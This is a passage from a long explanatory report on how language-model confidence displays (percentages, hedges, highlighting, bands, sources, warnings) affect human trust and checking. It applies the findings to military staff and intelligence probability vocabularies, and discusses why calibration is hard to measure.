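| Right answer higher than wrong answer | Trust, before learning the truth | 0.08 |
| Right answer higher than wrong answer | Trust, after learning the truth | 1.94 |

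A $d$ of 0.13 means that about 54% of the time, a random person who saw the label would trust the chatbot more than one who saw the percentage. These small differences between displays were no longer significant once people knew whether the answer was right.

Average trust is also the wrong measure for choosing a form, because it combines people who saw high confidence with people who saw low confidence. A form that raises trust in both cases doesn't help the officer decide what to check. It is more useful to compare the two cases: people rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 out of 5 with high confidence and 3.62 with low confidence, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. The gap didn't differ significantly between labels, bubbles, percentages and sentences. On this evidence, no form conveys the score better than another, and none conveys it strongly.

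The study's design may explain the weak effect. Participants saw one screenshot and had nothing to decide, so they had little reason to use the display. Warren and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they measured perceptions, not behavior.

They also found that when the display had shown high confidence, trust fell further after the truth came out, and they suggest that designers prefer cautious displays. Part of the larger fall may reflect the higher trust that high confidence had created. Deliberately low scores would also cause the officer to make unnecessary checks.

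### Scoring the whole answer, each step or each word

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and recorded what they did. Each question came with an answer written by GPT-4o mini, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants were split into four groups of 48 and could open the links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

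One group saw no score. A second saw a bar showing the model's verbalized uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty. The fourth saw the answer with a red background behind each word, darker for words the model had given a lower probability.

| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final answers right |
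|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Marking individual words was meant to show doubt, but it raised people's overall agreement with the model's answers from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about 6 points on both right and wrong answers, so the marks made people more willing to accept answers without helping them choose which to accept. None of the differences in final accuracy was significant.

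A likely problem with word-level marks is that a low token probability often reflects a choice of wording. In "the bridge carries roughly 70 tonnes", the model may split probability between "roughly" and "about" while giving a wrong figure of 70 a very high probability. The display would then shade "roughly" and leave the dangerous error unmarked. Some participants said the marks showed them where to check, while others called them "visual noise".

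Highlighting can work better when it marks something the reader has to act on. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which programmers finished faster when the display highlighted the code they were likely to edit. They also cite Bo, Wan and Anderson, who found that highlighting uncertain text reduced over-reliance but led people to reject more correct answers. For the officer's tool, the designer could score each load limit separately and highlight those with low scores, instead of shading every word.

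The step-by-step diagram led people to check less. They opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without scores, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. The exact drop in link clicks is doubtful, because the paper elsewhere gives 11.8% for right answers and 20.4% for wrong ones in the same group, which can't average to 31.8%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking.

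The remaining checks were better targeted. People with the diagram searched the web for 33.9% of the wrong answers and 15.7% of the right ones, while the group without scores showed no significant difference between the two. Better targeting would help an officer with time for only 30 checks, but only if checking revealed the errors. In the experiment, people with the diagram still agreed with about half of the wrong answers, as did people without scores. The questions were hard enough that even a careful web search often failed, whereas the engineers' checks usually succeed.

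The team used the model's own scores and deliberately didn't select answers for which those scores were good. So the experiment shows what people do with typical raw scores, and it can't rule out a benefit from corrected ones. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the level of detail, because each display used a different scoring method and a different picture. The diagram rearranged the answer into arguments, which alone could have made the answer look more thoroughly researched.

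### Phrases that express doubt

A phrase is harder to overlook than a bar beside the text. In *I'm Not Sure, But...*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of hedge on 404 people, using eight yes-or-no medical questions. The AI responses were based on real ones from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were right. For one group, half of the responses began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A third group saw the responses without hedges, and a fourth had no AI. Everyone could search the web.

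The experimenters randomly chose which responses to hedge, so a hedge didn't indicate an error. First-person hedges still raised participants' accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges raised it to 67.9%, but that increase wasn't statistically significant. People without any AI were the most accurate, at 74.2%.

| What people saw | Their accuracy when the AI was right | Their accuracy when the AI was wrong |
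|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, response without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, response with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, response without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, response with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have the stronger effect. That is true of the group averages, but the two kinds of hedge didn't differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. Within each group, the pattern reverses. An impersonal hedge lowered agreement with the response it was attached to by 14 points, from 84.7% to 70.9%, while a first-person hedge lowered it by 6 points, which wasn't significant.

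First-person hedges seem to have made people more careful with all the responses, including those without a hedge. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with about 33% in both the impersonal group and the group that never saw a hedge. Participants' explanations fit this pattern. In the first-person group, 20.7% blamed the limits of the AI, which are a reason to doubt everything it writes, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. More people in the impersonal group blamed a hard question or conflicting sources, which would be a reason to doubt only that answer.

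If the score separates correct answers from incorrect ones well, an impersonal hedge is the better candidate because it mainly affects the answers it appears on. If the score is poor and officers trust the tool too much, a first-person hedge might do more good, but first-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges).

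The gain in accuracy also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the table, an impersonal hedge costs 11.7 points when the AI is right and gains 15.2 points when it is wrong. With half of the responses wrong, the net gain is about 2 points. For a tool that is right 80% of the time, a randomly placed impersonal hedge would lower accuracy by

$$0.8\times11.7-0.2\times15.2\approx6.3\text{ points}$$

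on the answers that carry it. The corresponding loss for a first-person hedge is less than 1 point. A hedge has to fall mostly on wrong answers to be worth its cost in a good tool.

Another experiment, in *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (Xu, Song and Lee, 2025), had 156 people play Codenames, a word-guessing game, with advice from a simulated language model worded to express low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty did best on trust, satisfaction and performance, however accurate the advice was. This is a reason to avoid extreme wording when the designer knows nothing about a particular answer. But if a tool expresses medium uncertainty about everything, the officer can't use the wording to choose what to check. A word game also has little in common with checking a load limit.

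*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) cites both experiments as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty improve trust, satisfaction and accuracy. Neither experiment shows that reliability matters, because one placed its hedges at random and the other found the same level of expressed uncertainty best whatever the model's accuracy. The earlier simulation by Steyvers and colleagues is better evidence, because its phrases depended on the model's confidence score. The later finding that hedging every response works as well as hedging some is closer to the result from Kim and colleagues, where much of the benefit came from general caution.

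### Calibrating the wording itself

Percentages and phrases have opposite weaknesses. A percentage suggests more precision than the designer has. The earlier correction to 75% had an interval of 69% to 81%, so nothing justified displaying 75% rather than 74% or 77%. Rounding to the nearest 5 or 10 points removes most of the false precision and does little harm unless it moves a score across the officer's break-even point.

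A phrase doesn't suggest false precision, but different readers take it to mean different probabilities. Suppose a wrong answer loses five hours, so the break-even point is again 80%, and the tool displays "probably" for answers that are right 85% of the time. If half the officers read "probably" as 70% and the other half as 90%, the first half will check and the second half won't. Together they will lose an average of 0.875 hours per answer to checking and errors, compared with 0.75 if everyone read it as 85%. Some organizations reduce this variation with an official vocabulary that assigns each phrase a range of probabilities.

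One advantage of phrases over numbers is that they can show what is in doubt. "The bridge will probably carry the transporter" makes clear that the bridge might not hold, while "85% confident" leaves the reader to work out what the 85% is a percentage of.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes variation between readers in its measurement. It represents a confidence phrase by a Beta distribution over the probabilities that different readers might take from it. The distribution has parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its mean is $\mu=\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and the larger the sum $\kappa=\alpha+\beta$, the more closely readers agree.

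1. Build a dictionary of phrases. The team collected hedging phrases from three large models, had another model put each one into many sentences, and asked three smaller models how confident the sentences sounded. The ratings give each phrase its own curve.
2. Score the new answer. In the version that worked best, the model answers the question 20 times. If 18 of the answers agree, $\alpha=18$ and $\beta=2$, so the mean is 90%.
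3. Correct the mean with Platt scaling and keep $\kappa$ the same. If the corrected mean is $\mu'$, the new parameters are $\alpha'=\mu'\kappa$ and $\beta'=(1-\mu')\kappa$. With the earlier correction from 90% to 75%, they become 15 and 5.
4. Find the phrases whose curves are closest to the new one. The program shortlists 30 phrases by their means and keeps the 5 with the most similar shape.
5. Give the phrases and the original answer to a language model, which rewrites the answer to sound as confident as the corrected score.

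Yeh and colleagues tested this on five open models and three sets of questions, fitting the correction on 30% of each set and testing on the rest. When they used agreement among samples as the confidence score, the calibration error of the wording fell by 45% to 59%. It fell by 30% to 62% when they fitted the correction on one set and tested it on another. When they gave the rewriting model only the target curve, without suggested phrases, it preserved the content of the answers equally well but matched the target confidence less closely.

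No people read the rewritten answers, and the three small models that judged them had also rated the phrases for the dictionary. The test therefore mostly shows that the method can produce wording that those models rate as intended. The team did compare the models' ratings with human ratings of uncertain language that Tao and colleagues collected, which makes the results more credible, but officers may read the phrases differently. A designer can replace the models' phrase ratings with little effort by asking a few dozen officers what probability they take from each phrase.

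Matching the shape of the curve also makes less sense for the best-performing version. Its $\kappa$ is always 20 because the model answers 20 times, so it doesn't measure how much readers agree. Matching the mean probably accounts for most of the benefit. Rewriting is also risky, because a model that rewrites a sentence about a load limit can change the limit. In the officer's tool, inserting one of a few tested phrases into a fixed sentence would be safer.

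### Percentages or broad bands

Another way to avoid false precision is to show only a broad band, such as "high" for scores of 80% or more. Bands seem less affected by miscalibration than percentages are. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and every score is 4 points too high. Every displayed percentage would be wrong, but only the 8% of answers scored between 80% and 84% would have the wrong label.

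But the percentage would mislead an officer with a break-even point of 80% on the same answers, since an error does harm only if it moves the percentage across that point. When the edge of the band is at the break-even point, both displays lead to the same decisions and the same losses, and the band hides only errors that would not have changed a decision.

Bands need less data than separate percentages. If 200 held-out answers fall evenly into two bands, and 85% of those in the upper band are right, the standard error of that figure is about 3.6 points, less than half of what it would be for each of ten bins. A designer can therefore verify the claim "at least 80% of these answers are right" with far fewer labelled answers than ten separate percentages would need.

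A confidence band hides differences in accuracy that can matter when the stakes change. Suppose the "high" band contains 50 answers that are right 82% of the time and 50 that are right 98% of the time, and checking an answer takes one hour.

| | Wrong answer loses 5 hours | Wrong answer loses 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Best use of the percentages | Check none: 50 hours | Check the 50 answers at 82%: 60 hours |
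| Best use of the band | Check none: 50 hours | Check all or none: 100 hours |

At the lower stakes, the band works as well as the percentages. At the higher stakes, the break-even point rises to 90%, which is also the average accuracy in the band, so an officer who sees only the band can do no better than check everything or nothing. The officer loses 40 hours by using the band instead of the percentages, because the band doesn't show which answers are at 82%. The band also gives no way to rank the 100 answers, so their AUC falls from 0.72 with percentages to 0.5.

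None of the experiments directly tested whether labels or percentages work better when calibration is imperfect. Warren and colleagues compared the two, but only at two widely separated confidence levels, and did not vary how accurate the scores were. Based on the arithmetic, a band is better when all the decisions have similar stakes and labelled answers are scarce. A rounded percentage is better when the same tool is used for decisions with very different stakes, such as those in a training exercise and a river crossing under fire. The designer can also show the band with its measured accuracy, for example "high: 90 of the last 100 answers in this group were right", so that officers at least know what the label means.

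### Sources, refusals and general warnings

Unlike a score, a source lets the officer check whether the answer is right. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted to see the exact passage that supported a claim, partly because some had followed links to pages that didn't exist.

People may trust an answer because it cites a source, without opening the source. Sohn and colleagues (2025), summarizing earlier research, report that a citation can raise trust even when it is irrelevant, and that about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations don't support the answer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people given AI responses opened a link on 31% to 35% of questions, but said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources on 64% to 72%. One participant assumed that an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it.

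For the officer's tool, a link to a 200-page survey is therefore much less useful than the line that gives the bridge's load limit and inspection date. The officer can compare that line with the model's answer in seconds and catch a misquoted or invented load limit. The comparison won't reveal an error in the survey, so it doesn't replace the engineers. As with scores, the designer should also test the displayed passages, by measuring how often they support the answer.

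When the score is low, the tool can decline to answer. The earlier table gives a rough idea of when that helps. Compared with seeing a response that never hedged, having no AI raised people's accuracy by 31.7 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 10.6 when it was right. If $a$ is the chance that the response is right, having no response is better when

$$31.7\,(1-a)>10.6\,a$$

which means when $a$ is below about 75%. The comparison with a hedged response is less favorable to declining. Against a response with a first-person hedge, having none is better only when $a$ is below about 53%. These thresholds belong to one set of medical questions and to people who could search the web, and 93% of the group without AI said they had done so. People who get a refusal may also behave differently from people who never had an AI.

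If an officer would check every low-scored answer anyway, a refusal mainly prevents a wrong load limit from influencing the engineers before they look it up. But it also removes a possible starting point for the check, and if the threshold is fixed at 80%, it hides answers that would have been usable in a less consequential plan. Refusing only part of an answer may be a good compromise. For example, the tool could give five load limits and indicate that it has none for the sixth bridge. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which removing incorrect information from responses increased trust, but more trust helps only if the remaining information is right.

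General warnings are the easiest option to add, and many chatbots already display a line such as "AI can make mistakes". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared that line with a series of cards describing particular risks, each with an example of a bad response to a health question. In a sample of 500 US adults, average trust in language models for health information was 3.13 on a five-point scale with the one-line warning and 2.73 with the cards ($d=-0.45$). Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about AI in general. Explaining how language models produce errors made no significant difference.

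The cards didn't make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a model. People rated this confidence 3.97 with the one-line warning and 3.85 with the cards, which wasn't a significant difference. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether people's decisions became more accurate. Their experiment also can't show whether the short warning has any effect, because every participant saw either the warning or the cards. In the earlier experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson, a plain disclaimer improved people's choices on one of two tasks.

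A warning that appears beside every answer can make officers check more, but it can't help them choose which answers to check. Like Score A, it has an AUC of 0.5. A warning can help them choose only if it appears on some answers and not others, as "This tool is often wrong about masonry bridges" would. The designer can write that warning from the held-out results for each topic, even when the tool has no usable score for individual answers.

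## Confidence scores in front of commanders and staff officers

Unlike most participants in the experiments so far, commanders and staff officers have learned from intelligence reports that terms such as "likely" and "high confidence" have official meanings. A model's confidence score can conflict with those meanings.

### The official vocabularies

US intelligence analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community, the Director last approved the standards in June 2023. The directive defines seven degrees of likelihood and permits two sets of terms for them. British analysts use a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick, set out in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment*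 (2025).

| US terms | US range | British term | British range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to below 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
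| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to below 100% |

The American and British scales sometimes use different terms for the same probability. A chance of 42% is "unlikely" to an American analyst and a "realistic possibility" to a British one. The British ranges have gaps, so 77% has no exact term, while the American ranges share their endpoints, so 80% could be "likely" or "very likely". The designer of a tool for a multinational headquarters should take the terms from the current edition of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* and print the range beside each one.

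The United States and Britain both separate how likely an event is from how confident the analyst is in the basis for that judgment. Under ODNI's standards, this confidence can depend on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and how well the analyst understands the topic. British analysts rate it high, moderate or low. An analyst can have high confidence that the chance of an attack is roughly even, for example if excellent sources report that the enemy will attack only in clear weather and the forecast gives a 50% chance of clear weather. To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

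These rules respond to past failures. The National Intelligence University lists the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs among those that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required reviews of how well intelligence reports express uncertainty, and the 2007 version of the directive required analysts to explain the basis for their confidence. An interface that shows "90% confident" without explanation has the same fault as the 2002 estimate.

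### "Likely" with "90%" beside it

Suppose a model writes "An attack within 48 hours is likely" and the interface adds "90%". A commander with a fuel depot near the front would move it back only if the chance of an attack were above 85%, because the move would put the depot out of use for two days. Whether the commander moves it depends on what they take the 90% to mean.

| Meaning of "90%" | Chance of an attack | Move the depot? |
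|---|---|---|
| Probability of the attack | 90% | Yes |
| Probability that the answer is correct | About 50% to 82% | No |
| Quality of the evidence | 55% to 80% | No |

If 90% is the probability of the attack, it contradicts the sentence beside it, because under the directive a 90% chance is "very likely" and "likely" stops at 80%. A commander who notices this has to guess whether the word or the number is wrong.

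The number could instead be the probability that the answer is correct. According to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented in January 1976 with using percentages this way, to give the probability that a judgment was valid. Here the judgment is that an attack is likely, meaning that its chance is between 55% and 80%. If this judgment has a 90% probability of being right, and the chance of an attack could be anything from 0% to 100% if it is wrong, the overall chance of an attack is between 0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 0% = 49.5% and 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 100% = 82%.

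These two readings would be the same if the model had written "An attack will take place within 48 hours", because that sentence is correct exactly when the attack happens. The UK government describes its likelihood terms as giving the probability that an explanation or prediction is correct. The ambiguity arises because the output expresses uncertainty twice, in the sentence and in the score beside it.

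Someone used to intelligence reports may also take 90% as "high confidence", meaning that the evidence is good. They would then judge the chance of an attack from the word "likely" rather than from the 90%. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* discusses another sense of confidence, the margin of error in an opinion poll.

If the developer calculated a 90% confidence score by sampling the model ten times and measuring agreement, the score means only that nine of the ten responses described an attack as likely.

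The ambiguity doesn't affect every decision. If the commander is considering whether to have the troops dig in, and thinks this worthwhile at any chance above 20%, all three readings lead to the same order. For the depot, the designer could replace the display with a label like this one:

> The model estimates that an attack on the northern crossing between 0600 on 12 May and 0600 on 14 May is likely (55–80%). The evidence is two radio intercepts and one satellite image, the newest nine hours old. The duty analyst has low confidence in this evidence because both intercepts come from the same transmitter. Attacks followed 8 of the last 12 forecasts with this label, but 12 forecasts are too few to confirm the range.

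The only probability on the label is the probability of the attack, and the analyst's confidence is in a separate sentence. The place and times are exact, so anyone can check afterwards whether the attack happened. The label leaves out the 90% because it was the share of samples that agreed, which the commander has no use for. If the 90% had been the model's estimate of the chance of an attack, the label would read "very likely (80–95%)".

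The designer shouldn't let the model choose the term. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) finds that language models largely share people's ordering of probability words but not their calibration, so a model's "likely" may correspond to a number outside the official range. It is safer to ask the model for the probability of the attack, correct it if there are enough past cases, and then look up the term. CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* similarly says that human analysts should decide how likely an attack is, then find words that convey exactly that judgment. If the tool uses any other wording for probability, the British standards from PHIA, the office responsible for the Yardstick, call for its meaning to be stated and explained.

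### How people interpret the terms

Official definitions don't guarantee that people will use them. In an early survey, the CIA asked intelligence analysts and policy officers what odds they attached to various expressions. For "highly likely", the most common answer was 90% among analysts and 80% among policy officers. Both groups most often put "unlikely" at 20%, which is at the bottom of the directive's present range and below the British one. Respondents agreed even less about expressions of time. For "next few years", 19% chose two to three years, 30% chose two to four, and 34% chose two to five. The survey can't show how officers with today's training would answer, but it is a good reason to print both the probability range and the exact period.

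An opinion article in The Cipher Brief claims that analysts rarely use the directive's scale because it is restrictive and cumbersome. That is one writer's impression, but if it is right, officers often see "likely" in reports by analysts who had no particular probability range in mind.

### How people rely on machine advice

Over-reliance and under-reliance on automated systems have both contributed to deaths in military operations. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which errors by the Patriot missile's automated identification system and a practice of defaulting to its automated settings contributed to three deaths. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

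Horowitz and Kahn (*International Studies Quarterly*, 2024) studied reliance on advice in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then got a recommendation and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right, whether it came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. Each person judged ten aircraft after five practice rounds.

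People switched their answers more often when the adviser was described as fully tested. When the adviser was an AI, the switching rate also varied with participants' knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20% among those with the least, peaked at 25% in the middle, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as automation bias, their term for over-reliance. But the switching rate measures how willing people were to follow the AI, not how often it misled them.

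Skill at the task also mattered. Participants who got all five practice aircraft wrong switched their answers after more than 25% of AI recommendations, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. The participants were members of the public and averaged 2.65 correct practice answers out of five, about what guessing would give.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, when the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated probability of following it was 8.3% for cadets (95% interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the comparison group (15.0% to 21.3%).

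The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice accuracy and knowledge of AI. They suggest that military training explains it but acknowledge that they can't prove this. The public took part three years before the cadets and got 52% of practice answers right, compared with the cadets' 77%.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably doesn't measure under-reliance. They say the analysis covers trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and they count 516 such trials for the cadets. But 236 cadets did five easier rounds each and got AI advice in 44% of rounds, so only about 519 trials had any AI advice. The count therefore seems to include trials where the AI agreed with the cadet. In those trials, keeping the first answer would look like rejecting correct advice.

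The groups' responses to the adviser's description are the result most relevant to displayed scores. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as fully tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the accuracy of the advice was random under both descriptions, so the cadets were responding to a label unrelated to accuracy. Readers who pay attention to such labels will benefit more from a well-calibrated score, but a poorly calibrated one may also harm them more.

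Neither experiment used a language model, and "high confidence" described the adviser's testing, not the probability that a particular answer was right. No published trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested a language model's confidence display on officers or intelligence analysts. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* reports that CIA analysts are experimenting with ways to evaluate and cite AI-assisted work, and that one open question is what level of confidence should accompany it.

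### Why calibration is hard to measure

Attack warnings have clear outcomes, but they are rare. Suppose the tool gives a 90% chance of an attack 12 times in a year, and 9 attacks follow. The observed rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 43% to 95%. The designer can't tell whether the score is calibrated or 40 points too high. Reducing the standard error to 3 points would take about 100 forecasts, or more than eight years at this rate, and the provider will have replaced the model many times by then. Issuing a new 48-hour forecast every day adds little information, because consecutive forecasts cover some of the same hours and tend to be right or wrong together.

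Acting on a forecast can also change its outcome. Suppose 9 of 10 attacks forecast at 90% would have happened, but the commander sends reinforcements and the enemy calls off 3 of those 9. Only 6 attacks take place, so a perfectly calibrated score looks 30 points too high. Leaving out the cases where the commander acted doesn't solve this, because the remaining forecasts are mostly ones the commander didn't believe.

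Adversaries also adapt. If they learn that the tool treats radio silence as a sign of an attack, they can go silent when they have no plan to attack and keep transmitting when they do. A calibration correction fitted to last year's cases would then fail even though the model hasn't changed, so the designer can't wait for a model update before retesting.

Much of the data needed for a test is classified, so the designer has to run the model on a secure network and find people with clearance to grade its answers. Using famous crises from public history avoids this, but the model's training data probably includes how they ended. Its scores on those crises may look much better than they would on a new one.

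Other judgments never get a clear answer. ODNI notes that analysts' accuracy can be assessed "when all necessary information is available", which for an enemy's intentions may mean decades later or never. The answer may not even exist yet. *Words of Estimative Probability* considers an estimate of a possible attack where the answer might have been unknowable because the Soviets had not made a binding decision. Acting on a forecast can also prevent anyone from checking it. If the tool predicts that the enemy will escalate after a strike and the commander cancels the strike, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right.

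### Which tasks allow a test

| Task | How to grade an answer | When the result is available |
|---|---|---|
| Document lookup | Compare it with the passage in the document | Within minutes |
| Translation | A linguist marks errors that change the meaning | Within hours or days |
| Summary | Check each claim against the source, then look for omissions | Within hours or days |
| Attack within 48 hours | See whether it happens | After two days, but with few cases |
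| Enemy intent | Captured records or later testimony | Often years later, or never |
| Escalation after a strike | See how the enemy responds, using a definition fixed beforehand | Only if the strike takes place |

The designer can measure calibration on the first three tasks in the usual way, because a headquarters has plenty of documents and can grade answers without waiting for events. The Cipher Brief describes intelligence from imagery, intercepted signals and open sources as rich in data and measurable. Its examples include automatic translation from more than 90 languages at the National Security Agency and a CIA system that summarizes open sources.

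Summaries are the hardest of the three to score. A summary can leave out the one report that mattered even if every sentence in it is correct. Scoring each sentence can't detect that omission, so the designer needs a separate measure of how often the model omits important information.

The designer can ask the model about events that would indicate enemy intent, such as whether the enemy will bring bridging equipment to the river by Friday. If someone is watching the river, the staff will know the answer by Saturday. ODNI already asks analysts to name indicators that would change their judgments, so a staff may have a list of such events. With enough events, the designer can measure the model's calibration in predicting them. But the equipment might be there for an exercise or a deception, and a good record of predicting indicators doesn't show how well the model infers intent from them.

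A model's calibration on document lookup is weak evidence of its calibration on questions about enemy intent. If a tool is right 90% of the time when it gives a 90% score to an answer about load limits, an officer may assume that a 90% score on an answer about the enemy's plans is equally reliable. The accuracy record printed on a score's label should therefore include only answers to the same kind of question.
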